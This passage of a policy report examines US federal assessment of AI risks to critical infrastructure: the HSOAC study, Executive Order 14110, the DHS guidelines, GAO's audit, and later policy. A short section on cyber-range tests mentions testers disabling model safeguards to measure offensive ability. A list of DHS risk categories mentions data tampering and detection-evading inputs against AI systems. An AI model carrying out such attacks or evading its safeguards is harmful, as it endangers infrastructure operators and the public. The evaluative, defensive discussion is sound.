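In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) considered a more immediate danger, AI that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. They regarded its exact abilities and timing as unknown but told policymakers to expect malicious use, and they provided questions to guide government decisions in areas including law enforcement, finance, diplomacy and military action. They recommended continuing to run war games, bringing more AI experts into government, strengthening infrastructure and using AI responsibly in cyber defense. Unlike Gerstein and Leidy's safeguards, most of these measures would still help against attackers using AI from a developer that ignored American standards.

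### Tests of AI in cyberattack and defense

Researchers can test AI on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks, to measure some of the abilities that Hodgson and colleagues regarded as unknown. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses such ranges. If a model broke into a well-protected simulated company network on every attempt, without human help and at little cost, the implications for a power company would depend on the test conditions.

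Attacks can be easier in tests than in practice, because testers may switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability and a simulated network may have nobody watching it. A real utility's security team might notice an intruder and disconnect the affected computers. A member of the public would also have to get around a commercial model's safeguards, although a criminal with a stolen or unrestricted model of similar ability would not.

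In DHS's formula, such a result would be evidence about vulnerability. It wouldn't directly measure threat, because a test can't show how many people would attempt an attack, though a low cost would remove one reason not to. It also wouldn't show how serious the consequences would be. An attacker who broke into a utility's office network might still be unable to shut down its turbines, which may run on separate and unusual equipment with mechanical safety devices. But many real networks contain old software with known flaws, and some would be easier to enter than a well-protected simulation.

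AI can also help defenders. Security teams have long used machine learning to detect suspicious network activity, and newer models that write software can also look for flaws in it and suggest fixes. Such models could help with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain security property. Experts have traditionally needed years to write such a proof for a large program. If the proof covers the way people use the software, it can rule out a whole class of errors, leaving none of them for an attacker's AI to find.

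A power plant benefits only once its operator installs the corrected software. An office can often update its computers overnight, but a plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown and test the new version with decades-old equipment. During that time, an attacker can study the published correction to find the flaw in the old version. Faster discovery of flaws therefore helps infrastructure operators less than software companies, unless the operators can shorten the wait or isolate the equipment until the update is installed.

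## How the report relates to federal work under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Under that order, federal agencies were assessing the same risks as Gerstein and Leidy's report in the six months before it came out. The report and the federal work cover the same subject, involve the same department and were published in the same month, but public accounts of the two document no link between them.

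### What the order required

The order's text, printed in the Federal Register (2023), has a section on critical infrastructure that sets five main tasks.

| Task | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of using AI in each sector and consider ways to reduce them | Sector risk management agencies and other agencies that regulate infrastructure | 90 days (late January 2024), then at least once a year |
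| Publish best practices for financial firms on AI-specific cybersecurity risks | The Treasury | 150 days (late March 2024) |
| Write safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators | DHS, with the Department of Commerce and sector agencies | 180 days (late April 2024) |
| Take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory | The national security adviser and the White House budget director, coordinating the agencies | 240 days after the guidelines were complete (late December 2024) |
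| Set up an advisory board on AI safety and security | DHS | None |

The assessments had to cover how AI could make a system more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The fourth task was the most ambitious, because it could have turned advice into rules for the private firms that own much of the infrastructure. But the order only encouraged independent regulators, which the president doesn't directly control, to take part.

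Other sections of the order called for tests of AI models, whose results would have given Gerstein and Leidy firmer evidence of attackers' future abilities than published literature could. The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan and develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs that threaten infrastructure. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report the results of their safety tests to the government, including tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. Until officials set a different threshold, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

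### The missing link to HSOAC's report

According to RAND's annual report, CISA requested HSOAC's climate study to meet a 2021 executive order. The annual report doesn't connect the center's emerging-technology project to Executive Order 14110. This suggests that the AI report had a different origin, although the annual report doesn't discuss it by name.

Neither NISO's summary nor RAND's catalogue entry mentions Executive Order 14110, and the federal documents don't mention the report. DHS's press release on the guidelines (2024) credits CISA with leading the work. GAO traces the guidelines to the sector assessments, CISA's analysis of those assessments and existing government policy, and doesn't mention HSOAC or RAND.

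Any resemblance between the report and the guidelines most likely arose because both groups used DHS's established risk vocabulary. HSOAC gave the Coast Guard a full draft of its Arctic study so that a senior officer could prepare testimony, and it may have shared a draft of the AI report with CISA too. But CISA had already given the sector agencies its three categories of AI risk in December 2023, four months before HSOAC published, and the guidelines use the same three.

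### The DHS guidelines and framework

DHS released its guidelines on April 29, 2024. The law firm summary Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* gives examples of each category of risk:

- Attacks using AI include malware that operates on its own, automated physical attacks, and deception that tricks employees into giving access.
- Attacks on AI systems include tampering with a model's data and feeding it inputs designed to escape detection.
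- Failures in design and implementation include poor maintenance, statistical bias, and relying on AI too much or too little.

To reduce these risks, the guidelines adopt four steps from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means building an organization that takes AI risk seriously and is open about it. Mapping means understanding where and how the organization uses AI and what could go wrong. Measuring means tracking the risks with repeatable methods, and managing means deciding which risks come first and keeping controls in place. A water utility that uses AI to schedule its pumps might put one manager in charge, list the pumps that depend on the software, record how often the software's schedules are wrong, and keep a manual schedule ready.

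In the sector assessments, according to GAO, the agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS sorted into ten categories such as forecasting, event detection and physical security. The agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. Much like Gerstein and Leidy, they also expected adversaries to use AI to extend their current methods of cyberattack.

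DHS followed with a *Roles and Responsibilities Framework* in November 2024. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the framework divides voluntary responsibilities among five groups: cloud computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. DHS considered each group's role in securing the computing environment, designing models responsibly, governing data, deploying systems safely, and monitoring their performance and effects.

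For an AI system that forecasts electricity demand, the cloud provider would check its hardware and software suppliers and encrypt customers' data. The developer would test the model for bias and possible failures, and support an independent assessment if the model posed a heightened risk. The utility would protect the system from intruders and tell the public how it uses AI. Gerstein and Leidy did not divide their safeguards among different parties in this way.

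DHS wrote the framework in consultation with the advisory board that the order required. Its members included the chief executives of leading technology and infrastructure companies, along with people from civil society. Companies were probably more willing to accept advice their own leaders had helped shape, but those leaders also had a say in what DHS would ask of them. Morrison Foerster contrasts the framework with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes legal obligations on high-risk AI in infrastructure, including human oversight and traceable results.

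| | HSOAC report | April 2024 guidelines | November 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Inform DHS about an emerging technology | Help owners and operators reduce risk | Divide responsibility along the AI supply chain |
| Time horizon | Ten years | Mainly current uses, with updates planned | Measures that organizations can adopt now |
| Method | Judge availability, then build risk scenarios | Analyze the sector assessments and apply NIST's four steps | Consult the advisory board and match five groups to five areas of work |

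The three documents complement one another. An operator deciding how to test a product this year would find the guidelines or the framework more useful, while a research manager deciding which defenses to develop for 2030 would need a forecast like HSOAC's.

### The Government Accountability Office's review

GAO reviewed the first sector assessments between February and December 2024. Nine lead agencies had submitted 17, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for the elections subsector of government facilities. GAO took six criteria from federal guidance and checked them with experts, including some at DHS.

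| Criterion | Results for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk by measuring both likelihood and impact | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

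No assessment fully met all six criteria. The biggest gap was likelihood, which only one of the 17 identified, and even that one didn't fully meet the criterion for identifying risks. An agency that knows a failure would be serious, but not how likely it is, can't tell whether to fund work on it ahead of other risks. GAO linked the poor results on the last criterion to the same problem, since the agencies had not worked out which risks were greatest before choosing measures.

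The agencies said that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. CISA sent out its template in December 2023, which left them less than two months before the January 29 deadline. The template did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match measures to risks. Most agencies said they had followed DHS's guidance, which helps explain why their work was weakest in those three areas.

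The White House (2024) announced in *Key AI Accomplishments*, published on the order's first anniversary, that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due that year. This is compatible with GAO's finding that the sector assessments arrived on time but incomplete, and the number of finished tasks is a poor measure of whether anyone understood the risks better.

CISA issued an improved template in August 2024. It asked agencies to define threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, to use percentages or rankings, and to match measures to specific uses of AI. The template didn't fully address likelihood, and CISA officials said the November framework covered the level of impact but not likelihood.

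GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps in its guidance and template and share the new versions with all the lead agencies. DHS agreed and planned to finish by March 31, 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and GAO gave a new completion date of March 31, 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy, during which it had paused work on a 2024 presidential memorandum about protecting infrastructure. It didn't expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and said agencies would then need more time to act on it.

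### Whether HSOAC's method would have filled the gaps

HSOAC's method would have filled only some of the gaps. Gerstein and Leidy's scenarios cover threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond to three of the four elements of risk that GAO looked for. Neither NISO's nor prog.world's account includes a separate estimate of the fourth, likelihood, so a sector agency that copied only the scenarios would still have had the same main gap.

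The judgment of technology availability would have been more useful, because GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability, and that depends partly on the tools attackers can get. An agency could have used the five factors to rate that capability. In assessing a water utility, the agency might rate a forged phone call from a manager as highly likely to work, because voice-cloning tools are cheap and easy to get. It might give a lower rating to an AI system that takes over unfamiliar pump controllers without human help, and set a date to reassess it.

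Such ratings would be rough and would give little indication of whether anyone wants to attack a particular utility. They would also depend on a forecast of AI's progress, and the 2024 forecast soon became outdated. Yearly assessments would have limited that problem, since an agency could correct a bad rating within 12 months. Dividing the decade into shorter periods, as the drone volume does, would also have helped.

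HSOAC's climate study rated national functions on a common scale, which made it a better model for measuring harm than the AI report. The researchers also considered how trouble in one function could spread to others, especially those that need electricity. RAND says they built on a framework from the COVID-19 pandemic and designed the new one for repeated use alongside CISA's existing work. HSOAC had therefore already adapted one method to two dangers for CISA. Even without comparable data on AI, ranking functions by potential harm would have given the sector agencies a common starting point.

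### Federal policy after the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The revocation ended the order's requirement for agencies to submit a second round of sector assessments, which had been due at the end of that month. GAO's later update doesn't record whether the agencies submitted them.

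The revocation also ended the order's instruction to work toward mandatory guidelines, about four weeks after the deadline for that step. Companies could still use the guidelines and the framework, which had always been voluntary, and Morrison Foerster thought the framework's recommendations might become an industry standard. DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees in January 2025, leaving the advisory board with no members.

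In 2025, the administration also eliminated DHS's framework for working with infrastructure operators. Experts and operators objected, according to Geller's *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (2026), and DHS proposed a replacement in July 2026. The interruption makes AI harder to assess, because companies know far more than federal agencies about the software in their plants. In the first round of assessments, 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's question said the agencies had asked for their views.

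CISA continued to give technical advice, and in December 2025 it joined agencies from several other countries in publishing principles for AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Under the principles, operators should learn how AI can fail, check that they have a good reason to use it, decide who is accountable, and build in human oversight and a way to fail safely. This is closer to what an engineer needs than Gerstein and Leidy's call for constraints based on human norms. But advice on using AI well doesn't replace an assessment of which sectors face the greatest risk.

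President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on June 2, 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order aims to protect critical infrastructure, among other goals, and directs agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of federal systems. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order favors voluntary cooperation with industry and disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance approval for AI models. Order 14110 also relied heavily on voluntary guidelines but directed officials to take steps toward making them binding.

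After attacks on water systems, Representative Josh Gottheimer and sponsors from both parties introduced a bill for a $100 million CISA pilot program (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The program would give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models for their own defense. This would address the cost of the technology, but not a small utility's shortage of expert staff.

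CISA's role has become less certain. The White House left it out of a new AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA led the 2024 guidelines and ran the sector assessments, so it has more experience with AI risks to critical infrastructure than any other federal agency.

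### The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

Gerstein and Leidy studied AI as something that operators and attackers use. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the president designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector as the developers of AI models, the data centers that run them, the makers of specialized chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

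ARI relies on four tests that CISA proposed for any new sector:

- Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would do severe damage to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions don't manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

ARI's case is strongest on the second test, because only a handful of companies build the models on which other sectors increasingly depend, and a flaw in one model could affect banks, hospitals and utilities at the same time. The first test is harder to pass because the proposed sector overlaps with existing ones. Chip factories, communications links and software companies already have lead agencies, and a new designation could leave a data center answering to several of them.

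In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reports that ARI wants CISA to lead the cybersecurity work. The choice could be contentious. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy.

A designation also raises civil liberties objections. Industry groups have lobbied for one too, and Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, argues that they want it to expand funding and surveillance. According to Boguslaw, the groups have spent months seeking wider powers for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about US citizens, while public mistrust of AI companies and data centers has grown. A designation could be written to cover technical information, such as signs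 of an intrusion, without covering information about protesters or customers.

Even a carefully written designation wouldn't ensure that anyone measures the risk. All 16 existing sectors had a lead agency and a channel to CISA in January 2024, but none produced an assessment that met GAO's criteria. A lead agency for AI would need the guidance on likelihood that DHS now expects to finish in 2027.
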